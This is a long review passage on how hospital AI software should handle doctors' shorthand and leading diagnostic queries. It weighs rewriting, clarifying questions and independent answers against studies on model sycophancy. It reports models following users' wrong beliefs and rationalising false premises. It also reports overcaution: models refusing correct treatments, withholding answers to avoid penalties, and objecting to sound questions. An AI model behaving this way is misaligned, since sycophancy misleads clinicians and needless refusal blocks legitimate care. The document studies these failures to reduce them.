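Hospitals can't wait for a trial of that size before deciding what their software should do with a doctor's words. To compare the choices on one case, suppose the doctor treating the invented patient writes in shorthand and also asks a leading question: "44F, SOB + dry cough 2/7, LHF 4/7 ago, COCP. HR 104, sats 94% RA, T 37.8. This is CAP, right? Which antibiotic?" By LHF she means a long-haul flight. The software could do any of these:

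- Pass the query on as written. The assistant may recommend a sensible antibiotic and never mention a clot. But it does receive her judgement, and she knows exactly what she asked.
- Rewrite it silently. The model might receive "A 44-year-old woman with left heart failure four days ago now has breathlessness and a dry cough. What is the most likely diagnosis?" Her opinion is gone, but so is the flight, and she can't tell why the answer discusses heart failure.
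- Show her the rewrite for approval. She can correct "left heart failure" in seconds, if she reads the rewrite before clicking.
- Ask a clarifying question. "Does LHF mean long-haul flight or left heart failure?" clears up the abbreviation but leaves her opinion in the query.
- Answer twice, once from the facts alone and once from the whole query. If only the first answer lists embolism, she can see what her opinion may have done to the second. Both answers still depend on reading LHF correctly.
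- Ask how sure she is. If she answers "60%", the software can add that to the query, and a hedge made models less likely to follow a wrong lead in earlier experiments. If she is certain, her answer won't help and could make things worse.

### A rewriting experiment on 2,697 queries

The main experiment in *Green Shielding* tested silent rewriting on 2,697 questions that patients had sent to doctors through the website HealthCareMagic. The researchers used a model to select questions that asked for a diagnosis. A model then rewrote each one as a short third-person case, without the emotion and irrelevant detail, and a check compared the clinical facts in the two versions. Five models each answered both versions five times.

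Nobody knew these patients' final diagnoses, so the researchers couldn't mark the answers right or wrong. Instead, they had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 draw up three reference lists for each case. $P$ contains up to ten plausible diagnoses. $H$ contains the highly likely ones, and $S$ contains the dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. $H$ and $S$ are both drawn from $P$ and usually have one to three diagnoses each. A diagnosis went on a list if at least two of the three models included it.

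If $D$ is the list of diagnoses in an answer, and $\approx$ means that a model judged two names to be equivalent, the scores are

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{|\{d \in D : d \approx p \text{ for some } p \in P\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{coverage of } H = \frac{|\{h \in H : h \approx d \text{ for some } d \in D\}|}{|H|}$$

and coverage of $S$ works in the same way.

For the invented patient, $P$ might contain pneumonia, embolism, bronchitis and asthma, $H$ pneumonia and embolism, and $S$ only embolism. An answer listing pneumonia and bronchitis would score 100% for plausibility, 50% for coverage of likely diagnoses and zero for coverage of dangerous ones. An answer listing all four, plus a stomach ulcer, would score only 80% for plausibility but 100% for coverage of both likely and dangerous diagnoses. A doctor worried about missing a diagnosis should prefer the second answer.

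The table shows the average scores before and after rewriting.

| Model | Plausibility | Likely diagnoses covered | Dangerous diagnoses covered | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.53 → 3.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.48 → 3.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.62 → 3.58 |
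| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.63 → 3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.73 → 3.55 |

Rewriting the query made every model's list of diagnoses shorter and slightly more plausible, but every model also missed more of the likely and dangerous conditions. Multiplying a list's length by its plausibility gives a rough count of its plausible diagnoses. By that count, 70–77% of the diagnoses that disappeared were plausible.

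After rewriting, the share of answers that included a warning that there was too little information to settle the diagnosis also fell, from 59–95% to 14–23%. The share of diagnoses that came with unsupported claims about the patient rose from 24–48% to 70–77%. These changes look like less cautious behaviour, although the researchers describe them as more cautious.

They also point out that rewriting made the models' answers more like those of the doctors who had originally replied on the website. Those doctors named 2.18 diagnoses on average and covered 41.3% of the likely conditions and 16.7% of the dangerous ones. A short reply may suit a worried patient, but an assistant that imitates it is much less useful to a doctor who already has her own short list of diagnoses.

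### Why the lists got shorter

The last line of each rewrite may have affected the results more than the neutral language did. Patients had asked many kinds of questions, often several at once, but the rewriter was instructed to end every case with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and never to ask for a list of possibilities. A model asked for one diagnosis will probably offer fewer. The five models' lists ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 diagnoses before rewriting and from 3.4 to 3.8 after it, as one would expect if the new question determined their length.

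A partial test in the same paper, which neutralized one group of features at a time, fits this explanation. Changing only the content (the patient's own guesses and irrelevant details) had little effect, while changing only the format or only the tone had more. The researchers didn't try the obvious control, which is to keep the rewritten case and end it with "What could explain this, and what must be ruled out?"

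The experiment also provides little evidence about removing a suspected diagnosis, because it's unclear how many of the patients' guesses remained after rewriting. The rewriter was instructed to keep a guess in the form "the patient wonders if X", but the extractor was supposed to leave out the patient's questions, and the checker was instructed to reject any diagnosis missing from the extracted facts.

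Rewriting could well have a smaller effect for clinicians. Nearly all the original queries (99.6%) were in the first person, and many expressed fear. Doctors' queries are usually in the third person and fairly unemotional, so there is less to rewrite. However, software could just as easily change a doctor's closing question, replacing a request for a differential diagnosis with a request for one answer.

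The reference lists add more uncertainty. When two clinicians reviewed them for 50 queries, both agreed that the list of dangerous conditions was incomplete in 20% of cases, and at least one thought so in 56%. Errors like these should affect both versions about equally, so rewriting probably did reduce coverage. But the exact percentages depend on what three models considered likely or dangerous, and the experiment can't show whether the longer lists would have led to more correct diagnoses.

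Telling a model to include dangerous conditions also has a drawback. When the researchers added that instruction to GPT-4.1-mini's system prompt, the model covered more of them, but its average list on rewritten queries grew from 3.76 diagnoses to 8.42.

### Errors in expanding abbreviations

Rewriting looks safer when it only tidies notation. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (Hier, Carrithers and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to standardize 1,618 notes from a US neurology clinic. Per note, GPT-4 expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations, corrected 3.3 spelling mistakes and replaced 3.1 informal terms. The expansions scored 4.74 out of 5 for quality.

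That score is a consensus between one human expert and GPT-4, which had also done the expanding, and the researchers don't report how many expansions were wrong. They compared 20 notes with the originals in detail and found no lost content, but a result from so small a sample is still compatible with losses in up to about one note in seven. Even if only 1% of expansions were wrong, independently of each other, about 15% of notes would contain at least one mistake.

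The notes were also an easy test of "MS", the best-known ambiguous abbreviation in the field, which can mean multiple sclerosis, mental status or morphine sulfate. Most of these patients had multiple sclerosis, and the prompt used "multiple sclerosis" as its example of how to expand MS. The invented patient's "LHF" is harder to expand because the context is a single line. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that models can't resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear. A rewriter that guesses anyway can replace the ambiguous abbreviation with a wrong term, and the rewritten query gives the answering model no sign that the original was ambiguous.

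Changing informal words can alter the meaning as well. In one of the study's examples, "feeling blue" became "symptoms of depression", which makes a patient's own words read like a clinical finding. Larger rewrites are riskier. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examined notes that a model had put into everyday language for patients. The rewritten notes read more fluently, but the researchers found misinterpreted findings, distorted content, wrong attributions and mistakes with abbreviations. They found no omissions, so checking only for missing facts could miss serious errors.

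Software can reduce these risks by using more context and keeping the original term. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes a system that helps experts match clinical text to a standard list of medical terms. The system uses the department to choose between meanings, so "PCI" from a cardiology ward becomes "Percutaneous Coronary Intervention (PCI)", a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. Keeping the abbreviation in brackets lets a reader notice a wrong guess. The department can also point to the wrong meaning, as it would for LHF on a cardiology ward.

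### Showing the rewrite to the doctor

In the same study, experts who chose from terms suggested by the software were more accurate than experts working unaided, and took about half the time. This supports showing suggestions to a person, but checking terms was these experts' whole job. A doctor with patients waiting is more likely to approve a rewrite without reading it properly.

A good display would therefore draw attention to whatever the software had to guess. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025), a general study of chatbot queries, includes a prompt that could be adapted for this. The rewriting model first decides whether the query needs changing. If it does, the model proposes one or more versions and lists every assumption behind any information it added. For the invented patient, the screen could show a single line above the rewrite, "Assumed: LHF = long-haul flight," which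 the doctor can check faster than a whole paragraph.

Expanding abbreviations visibly would help human readers too. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* tested software that prompts hospital staff to replace abbreviations as they write. It cites a Sydney study in which up to 47% of family doctors misread common abbreviations from a hospital's letters. Confirming "long-haul flight" once could keep the next clinician who reads the note from misreading the abbreviation.

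### Removing the opinion

The best evidence for rewriting comes mostly from outside medicine. For *Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical topics. They rewrote each question as ten assertions, with openings such as "I believe..." or "I am convinced...", and gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models scored the answers for sycophancy. Answers to the questions showed almost none, while answers to the assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose with the strength of the stated conviction.

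The researchers then compared ways of reducing it. The figures below come from their statistical model, in which lower means less sycophantic.

| What the researchers did with an assertion | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| Told the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Had the model rewrite it as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| Had a separate model rewrite it and pass on only the question | −0.55 |

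Rewriting the query worked better than the plain instruction, and it worked best when the answering model received only the rewritten query. However, the questions had no clear right answers, so the study can't show that rewriting made the answers more accurate. The scoring also counted flattery and validation, which matter less in a diagnosis than whether the list of possible conditions includes the right one.

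Rewriting "This is pneumonia" as "Is this pneumonia?" would still name the diagnosis, and Kim and colleagues found that questions naming a wrong answer lower accuracy. For diagnosis, the software would have to remove the name of the disease from the question.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to keep the original words away from the model. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to take sides in 60 everyday disputes, varying only which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user on average. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other side.

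In related tests on race and gender, the researchers showed models a full description of a person, then a version without those details, and told them to consider only the second. The instruction moved their answers further from those of a model that had never seen the person's race or gender. If the same applies to a doctor's opinion, adding a neutral rewrite below the original query won't help much, and the software needs to send the facts in a separate conversation.

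The software should also show that separate answer directly to the doctor, because a model that merges the two answers can reintroduce the bias. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a similar gap in seven models, whose replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal than their independent judgements of the same online posts.

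Software may not need a rewriting model to separate opinion from fact. A screen with one box for the clinical facts and another for "What do you think it is?" would mostly separate the two. The software would send the doctor's own words to the model unchanged, leaving out the second box when it requested the independent answer. The boxes wouldn't remove an old diagnosis from a pasted record or recover a fact that the doctor left out because it didn't fit her theory.

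### Who should answer first

If the assistant gives an independent answer, someone has to decide when the doctor sees it. Everett and colleagues compared two orders in their randomized trial. The 27 AI-first physicians gave the model only the case and read its analysis before writing their own answers. The 43 doctor-first physicians answered using ordinary resources, such as Google, and then gave the model the case and their answers. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases.

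The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which could easily be chance. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The groups hardly differed in how well they weighed the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

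AI-first physicians averaged 631 seconds per case and doctor-first physicians averaged 688, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctor-first physicians who had not followed the instructions throughout. In some lapses, they pasted in the case without their answers, so the model received the same input as in the AI-first group. The main comparison includes these physicians, so it may slightly understate the effect of the order.

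The trial supports letting the model answer before it sees the doctor's opinion. It is weaker evidence that the doctor should read that answer before forming her own view, because the two groups differed both in when the model answered and in when the doctor read its answer. The model alone averaged 87% on these cases, so physicians who adopted its answers would have done well. With a weaker model or a less typical patient, physicians who did the same would repeat the model's mistakes, and Everett and colleagues suspect AI advice is more persuasive when it comes first.

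A third order could avoid both problems, though the trial didn't test it. The doctor would enter her diagnosis in a field that isn't sent to the model, the model would answer from the facts, and the screen would then show the two side by side. The software should enforce this sequence rather than rely on a system prompt. In the trial, a system prompt told the model to produce a joint analysis of its own and the physician's diagnoses, but the model failed to display one in 10% of doctor-first cases.

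### Keeping only the advice that recurs

A hospital can also leave the query alone and filter the answers. Lopez and colleagues tried this on the harmful steps that models had repeated from misleading plans. They took 20 answers to the same query and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of them. The average reduction in the share of repeated steps ranged from 57.9% for moderately harmful steps to 83.5% for potentially fatal ones. In 10 of the 21 model variants, filtering removed every potentially fatal step.

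The filter also removed good advice. It kept 73.1% of the helpful steps that the specialists had supplied and discarded 20.5%. The remaining 6.4% presumably never appeared in any answer. Lopez and colleagues see this as a trade-off that favours safety.

The benefit is less certain for a doctor who would otherwise ask once. The reductions compare the filtered list with everything in any of the 20 answers, but she would have seen only one answer. By the earlier estimate, a single answer repeats a potentially fatal step about 4% to 19% of the time, whereas the filtered list contains 5.3% of those steps. So the filter could cut her risk by about 70%, or not at all. A majority vote removes advice that a model gives occasionally, but it always shows her advice that the model gives 60% of the time.

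A more serious problem is that the filter would delete the most important suggestion for the invented patient, a scan for embolism, if only 8 of the 20 answers recommended it. A better design would require a majority before recommending a risky treatment, but would still show any dangerous diagnosis that appeared in several answers. Running a query 20 times also costs roughly 20 times as much, which a hospital could justify for a difficult diagnosis but probably not for every question about a drug dose.

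### When the software should ask

Unlike any kind of rewriting, clarifying questions can add facts. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an assistant that lists possible diagnoses and then chooses follow-up questions that should help distinguish them. On deliberately incomplete cases, it was up to about 27 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately, and made about 48% fewer errors. Those figures imply that the error rate fell from roughly 56% to 29%. For a doctor who left out the flight because she was thinking of pneumonia, "Any recent travel or leg swelling?" would help far more than a neutral rewrite of what she typed.

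Too many clarifying questions would drive doctors away, so the software also needs a way to detect when one is needed. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a medical question is ambiguous. When the detector flagged a question, the researchers replaced it with a clear version, and accuracy improved. This assumes that users always clarify perfectly, which is optimistic. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which hospitals don't normally have with commercial models.

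A simpler rule is to ask only when different readings would lead to different care. LHF qualifies because one meaning suggests a clot and the other suggests fluid on the lungs. Asking what "COCP" means is unnecessary if the model correctly interprets it as the combined pill.

### For and against rewriting

The main argument for rewriting is that it helps doctors who don't realise they need it, because software can make every query neutral without relying on them to flag doubt. Rewriting also leaves the model unchanged, which avoids a side effect of editing its weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* showed that removing a tiny set of a model's internal weights reduced sycophancy but also weakened the model's response to corrections from reliable sources.

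The obvious objection to rewriting comes from *Green Shielding*, where it made all five models lose likely and dangerous diagnoses. Supporters can fairly reply that the rewriter asked the wrong final question and that a better one might recover most of the loss, but somebody should test this before a hospital relies on it. Invisible errors are a harder objection to answer. If the software turns a mention of a flight into heart failure without showing the doctor the rewrite, the doctor can't catch the mistake, and the hospital then has to work out who was responsible.

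The argument for leaving the query unchanged is that its wording carries evidence and the doctor knows what she asked. Her "?PE" is worth three points on the Wells score, and models scored about 20 percentage points higher when a specialist's list included the right diagnosis. Newer models with more reasoning also lost little when the list omitted it. But much of that gain may come from copying the list, and it doesn't help a doctor who has missed the diagnosis. Leaving the query unchanged also keeps every leading question and every misleading line from the record.

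On balance, silently rewriting the doctor's query is hard to justify for diagnosis. Software can get most of the benefit by sending the facts to the model separately, and the model still answers the query as the doctor wrote it. This takes one more run of the model and a little more reading.

### Matching the method to the task

Rewriting makes more sense when the software can check its interpretation against a fixed set of possibilities. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to turn questions about cancer trials into database searches. It matches the drug and disease names in a question to those in a table of 159 trial records and shows the user the search it ran. It answered all 140 questions in a set written to resemble clinicians'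 requests, while seven alternatives using the same model answered 127 to 137.

On a harder set of questions, replacing terms with disease abbreviations, brand names or drug-class shorthand changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, but typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. Roy Choudhury and colleagues credit the name-matching for the perfect score, but removing it made no clear difference on a sample of the harder questions. Showing the search is useful whether or not name-matching improves accuracy, because the user can see if the system looked for the wrong drug.

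The table gives a reasonable starting point for other tasks.

| Task | Handling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a record or table | Rewrite as a search and show the search | The user can check it, and her opinion matters little |
| Editing or translating text | Pass on as written | The wording is what she wants help with |
| Checking a dose for an established diagnosis | Pass on as written, but ask about unclear terms or numbers | A wrong guess could change the dose |
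| Entering an order | Ask before acting if the request is ambiguous | The mistake could reach the patient |
| Using notes full of local shorthand | Expand visibly and keep the originals in brackets | Readers can spot a wrong expansion |
| Working out an uncertain diagnosis | Answer from the facts, then again with her opinion | She sees diagnoses that her opinion might have pushed out |
| Treating a suspected diagnosis | Answer her question and add a separate list of diagnoses from the facts | She may have skipped a step |

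Asking for a confidence level can supplement the last two, as long as the software doesn't skip the independent list because the answer is confident.

The software also has to recognise the task, and it could fail to do so with the invented doctor's query. It might treat "Which antibiotic?" as a simple drug question and pass it on as written, even though her "right?" shows that nobody has confirmed the pneumonia. When the record contains no confirmed diagnosis, the safer default is to answer the drug question and show the independent list beside the answer, even if most doctors will only glance at the list.

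## Training clinicians and training models

Showing doctors an independent list of diagnoses helps only if they read it and the model doesn't abandon a correct diagnosis when they object. Hospitals can teach doctors to write queries that steer the model less, and developers can train models to handle a doctor's opinion better.

### What tutorials teach

*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers clinicians five principles: be specific, give relevant context, refine the query after seeing the answer, protect privacy and fairness, and ask for answers tied to current guidelines. A doctor asking how to treat diabetes, for example, should include the patient's age, heart disease, kidney function and intolerance of metformin, and name the guideline.

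That is sensible advice for treating a known disease, but the five principles don't include keeping a suspected diagnosis out of the query. The tutorial also suggests having a model criticise a query before using it. In its example, a doctor with a coughing, feverish patient asks about the symptoms and risk factors of pneumonia. The criticism is that the query lacks patient details and guidelines. The improved version adds both and asks for a differential diagnosis, but it still starts with pneumonia.

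Another example would be better for its hypothetical patient. The doctor asks the model for possible diagnoses for a man with chest pain and breathlessness, and tells it to rule out life-threatening ones first, including pulmonary embolism.

Refining the query can also backfire. Liu and colleagues advise checking each answer for completeness, fit with guidelines and plausibility, then rewording the query if necessary. A doctor convinced that a patient has pneumonia may find an answer about blood clots implausible and reword her query until the assistant stops mentioning them.

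*An Organized Approach to Using Large Language Models for Medical Information* (Andalib, Spina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed order for the query: the patient's background, the main concern, specific details and the request. In its worked example, the main concern is an existing diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The team tried the format on three scenarios and measured the length and reading ease of the answers, but not their accuracy. In all three, the answers meant for patients were harder to read than those meant for physicians. Andalib and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and say nobody has formally validated it.

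### Which habits have evidence behind them

Getting the model's answer before sharing one's own opinion has the best support, though the evidence isn't strong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors whose model answered before it received their opinion did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, but not clearly better overall. The habit may also be hard to keep up, since some doctors strayed from their instructions even in the trial.

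Giving findings before an opinion is the same habit if the doctor waits for the model's answer in between. If she puts both in one message, the model receives her opinion before it answers, in whichever order she gives them. Lopez and colleagues found content steering when they supplied findings and opinion together.

The evidence for asking for alternatives comes from tests of models rather than studies of doctors using them. A prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects helped all six models in an experiment described below. However, Nadkarni and Omar found that telling models to avoid missing rare or serious conditions made them much worse at choosing the most likely one. "What could explain this, and what must I rule out?" is probably a safer request because it separates the two questions.

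Stating doubt made models less likely to follow a wrong lead in earlier experiments, but it can't help a doctor who has no doubts.

Some of the tutorials' other advice looks weaker. They recommend supplying more detail, but Siden and colleagues found that doctors who pasted in the whole case did not score higher. Asking for sources helps when checking a dose, but physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were more likely to accept an answer with apparently supportive sources, whether it was right or wrong.

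Liu and colleagues also suggest asking the same question three to five times and looking for a consensus, but they warn that a consensus may reflect the model's bias. That warning matters a lot when the question is leading. If a model agrees with a doctor 95% of the time whether or not she is right, and its answers are otherwise independent, it will agree with her all five times in 77% of cases.

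### Whether teaching changes anything

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to prompt training or no training and then compared their queries or diagnoses. Two related trials tested access to a model rather than training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked with or without GPT-4. According to MedPath's summary, they had no explicit training in prompting. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points.

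Training may explain some of that contrast, but all 60 physicians in the second trial received it, so the trial can't show what training added. The two trials also used different doctors and cases, and the type of task alone can change the result. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another GPT-4 trial, in which 92 physicians worked on management cases. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

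Nor did the 20-hour course described earlier make physicians immune to planted errors, as NEJM Clinician reported.

*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a non-randomized study in Sri Lanka, compared 59 final-year students in a tutor-led ChatGPT session with 28 who used ChatGPT on their own. The tutor supplied the prompts and the researchers measured students' knowledge, so the study can't show whether students learned to write better queries.

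A hospital could test whether a short lesson reduces leading queries with a fairly small trial. Suppose 20% of its doctors' queries are leading and the lesson halves that share. With ten queries per doctor and the same within-doctor correlation as before (0.2), about 55 doctors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Two clinicians who don't know which doctors took the lesson could label the queries. Repeating the count six months later would show whether the effect lasted. Showing that the lesson improves patients' diagnoses would take a far larger trial.

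### Rewarding a model for holding and for yielding

Developers can change how a model responds to a challenge during post-training, the stage after it has learned to predict text. Suppose a doctor disputes the model's answer, exactly one of them is right, and the evidence gives her a probability $p$ of being right. The developer gives reward $H$ when the model holds on to a right answer and $Y$ when it yields to a right correction. Holding earns $(1-p)H$ on average and yielding earns $pY$, so the model earns more by yielding when

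$$p > \frac{H}{H+Y}$$

If the rewards for holding ($H$) and yielding ($Y$) are equal, the model should yield whenever the doctor is more likely to be right. If the developer rewards only holding ($Y = 0$), the model should never yield. If the developer rewards only yielding ($H = 0$), it should always yield. Lopez and colleagues found models close to both extremes, although their tests can't show whether the rewards were responsible.

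Equal rewards are not enough if the training examples are one-sided. If every challenge is wrong, a model can earn the full reward by never changing its answer, without learning to assess an argument. *Euston* (2026), which trained a model to stop accepting false mathematical statements, acknowledges the same problem in its tests. Some test sets contained only false statements, so a model that always objected would pass.

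*Euston* also shows why a model that objects more often may not be useful. On a mixed set of true and false statements, the model objected to the false ones 27.5 percentage points more often. In a realistic collection where 1% of statements are false, only about 1.5% of its objections would be correct. Doctors' suspicions are wrong far more often than 1% of the time, so a larger share of a medical assistant's objections should be correct, but false alarms would still be a problem.

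A common way of testing medical models measures only whether they abandon correct answers under pressure. *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) recommends applying pressure only to answers that were initially correct, so that valid corrections don't count as sycophancy. This isolates the failure well, but a model that never changes its answers would score perfectly. Developers therefore also need to test whether models accept correct challenges to wrong answers. In training, they could give each case one sound and one unsound challenge with the same tone and job title, so that the model has to tell them apart by their medical content.

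Marking only the final answer may also miss flaws in the reasoning. Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026), in *SICD*, wrote ten emergency cases to test whether a model's reasoning follows the evidence or a diagnosis that the user pushes. They point out that reasoning can be fluent and consistent while following the user's false premise. Rewarding good reasoning might help, but a model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the marker. That would make the reasoning less useful for detecting outside influence, which Linzmayer and Elhadad found a model's reasoning revealed better than its replies did.

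### Silence and needless intervention

A model can also avoid disagreement by withholding information. *IatroBench* (2026) points out that if safety training penalises dangerous statements heavily and omissions barely, a model does better on average by refusing to answer. It cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of the errors were omissions.

*ClinAuth*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a simulated hospital to test how often models fail to object to harmful treatments and how often they refuse correct ones. An attending physician proposes a treatment, and the model evaluates it and controls access to the patient's electronic record. The researchers varied the physician's tone, the incentives in the system and the oversight arrangements. Across 20,000 simulations, leading models refused correct treatments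 in 17.08% of control cases and allowed fatal errors in 37.33% of harmful ones.

The overall error rate was 27.17%, which implies that about half the cases were harmful. Fatal orders are much rarer in a real hospital. If 10 of every 1,000 orders were potentially fatal and the models behaved the same way, they would let about four of those through and block about 169 correct treatments. Staff would soon learn to override such a system, perhaps even when it was right.

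*ClinAuth* links the two kinds of error to different training methods. It associates silence with direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and GRPO scores several answers to one prompt and reinforces the better ones. The paper associates needless intervention with RLHF and with a version of RLHF that uses AI raters instead of people.

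The reward probably matters more than the training method. In their standard forms, DPO and RLHF both aim for a model that favours preferred answers without differing too much from the original model. GRPO can work with almost any scoring rule. Developers also combine methods, which makes it hard to trace a commercial model's behaviour to any one of them.

Another experiment shows that DPO doesn't have to make a model passive about dangerous errors. *MediEval* (2026) tests how well models judge true and false medical statements about real patients. It also fine-tuned a model with a version of DPO that penalised unsafe confusions more heavily. The model's average score across categories rose by 16.4 points, and it stopped making "truth inversion" errors, in which a model gets a statement's truth backwards. But the model was judging statements rather than resisting a senior doctor, so this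 doesn't directly contradict *ClinAuth*.

### Prompts, temperature and a second model

Hospitals can't usually retrain a commercial model, but they can change its instructions or add another model. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested both approaches in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 exam cases and six older models. GPT-4o-mini played a patient who either described the case neutrally or insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The insistent patient stressed the findings that fitted his theory and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested picked one of four options without explaining its choice.

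The wrong belief lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 points. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' errors matched the patient's theory, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

The researchers then tried three instructions: look for the patient's bias, consider all relevant aspects, or separate facts from opinion before deciding. They also had o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, choose the diagnosis from the finished conversation. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column shows the gap between neutral and insistent patients when o1-mini made the diagnosis.

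| Model | Lost to the wrong belief | Look for bias | Consider all aspects | Separate facts from opinion | Lost when o1-mini diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 | 12.4 |
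| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 | 5.5 |

Zuo and colleagues call the gains from prompts limited and inconsistent. That is fair for two of the instructions, but the instruction to consider all aspects helped every model. The published comparison covers only insistent patients, so this prompt may improve diagnosis in general rather than protect against bias. Lowering the temperature didn't protect the models, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's score by another 13.3 points with insistent patients. At a lower temperature, a model gives its most probable answer more often, and that answer may be the one the patient suggested.

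Adding o1-mini raised accuracy with insistent patients by 9.7 to 38.7 points for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues report that this recovered about 90–140% of the lost accuracy in those five models. These figures overstate how well o1-mini protected against the wrong belief, because it was also better at diagnosing the neutral patients. With that advantage removed (last column of the table), adding o1-mini roughly halved the effect of the wrong belief in four models, reduced it slightly in Gemini 1.5 Pro and increased it in GPT-4o.

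When o1-mini conducted the whole conversation itself, the wrong belief lowered its score by only 2.1 points. It was probably weaker as a second model because it received a conversation that the patient's theory had already shaped. A hospital that adds a second model should therefore send it the original findings, not the conversation. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites research in which larger models were less sycophantic, but reasoning models sometimes rationalised the user's false belief.

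These patients held on to their theory more firmly than most real patients do, and they weren't doctors, so the effects may be a different size for clinicians' queries.

### When double-checking backfires

*MISP-Bench*, a preprint by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee, tested an instruction to verify the reasoning before answering. According to Yesil Science's summary, also titled *MISP-Bench* (2026), the researchers gave ten small open-weight models 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems under 13 prompt conditions. The instruction helped some models and had no effect on others, but made four of the ten worse. Yesil Science attributes this to weak reasoning, because a model that reasons poorly has more room to rationalise the user's mistake when it has to think for longer. It reports that the findings also held for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the instruction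 is safe with a leading commercial model.

The models adopted a wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common, tempting mistake and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. Doctors' mistakes are likely to be common, tempting ones.

In seven of the ten models, a wrong answer and a bad reason together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that developers need to neutralise both, not just one as Yesil Science concludes. Suppose the wrong answer alone lowers a model's score by 30 points, the bad reason alone by 20, and both together by 35. Removing the reason would still leave a loss of 30 points.

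Instructions can also make a model object too often. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that were constructed to resemble those of cancer patients and that each rested on a false assumption. No leading model corrected the assumption in more than 43% of the questions. Precautionary prompts raised the correction rate to 80%, but the models then found false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had judged sound, and their performance on other medical tests fell by a relative 10%. If one query in five rested on a false assumption, two-thirds of such a model's objections would be mistaken.

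### Why a model shouldn't ignore the doctor

Telling the model to ignore the doctor's opinion would discard good opinions along with bad ones. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a doctor's list of diagnoses raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 points when the list contained it, and lowered that share by 5.4 points when it didn't. Doctors had found the right diagnosis in 67 of the 92 real cases the experiment reused. At that rate, a model that ignored every list would include the right diagnosis about 13 points less often than one that used them.

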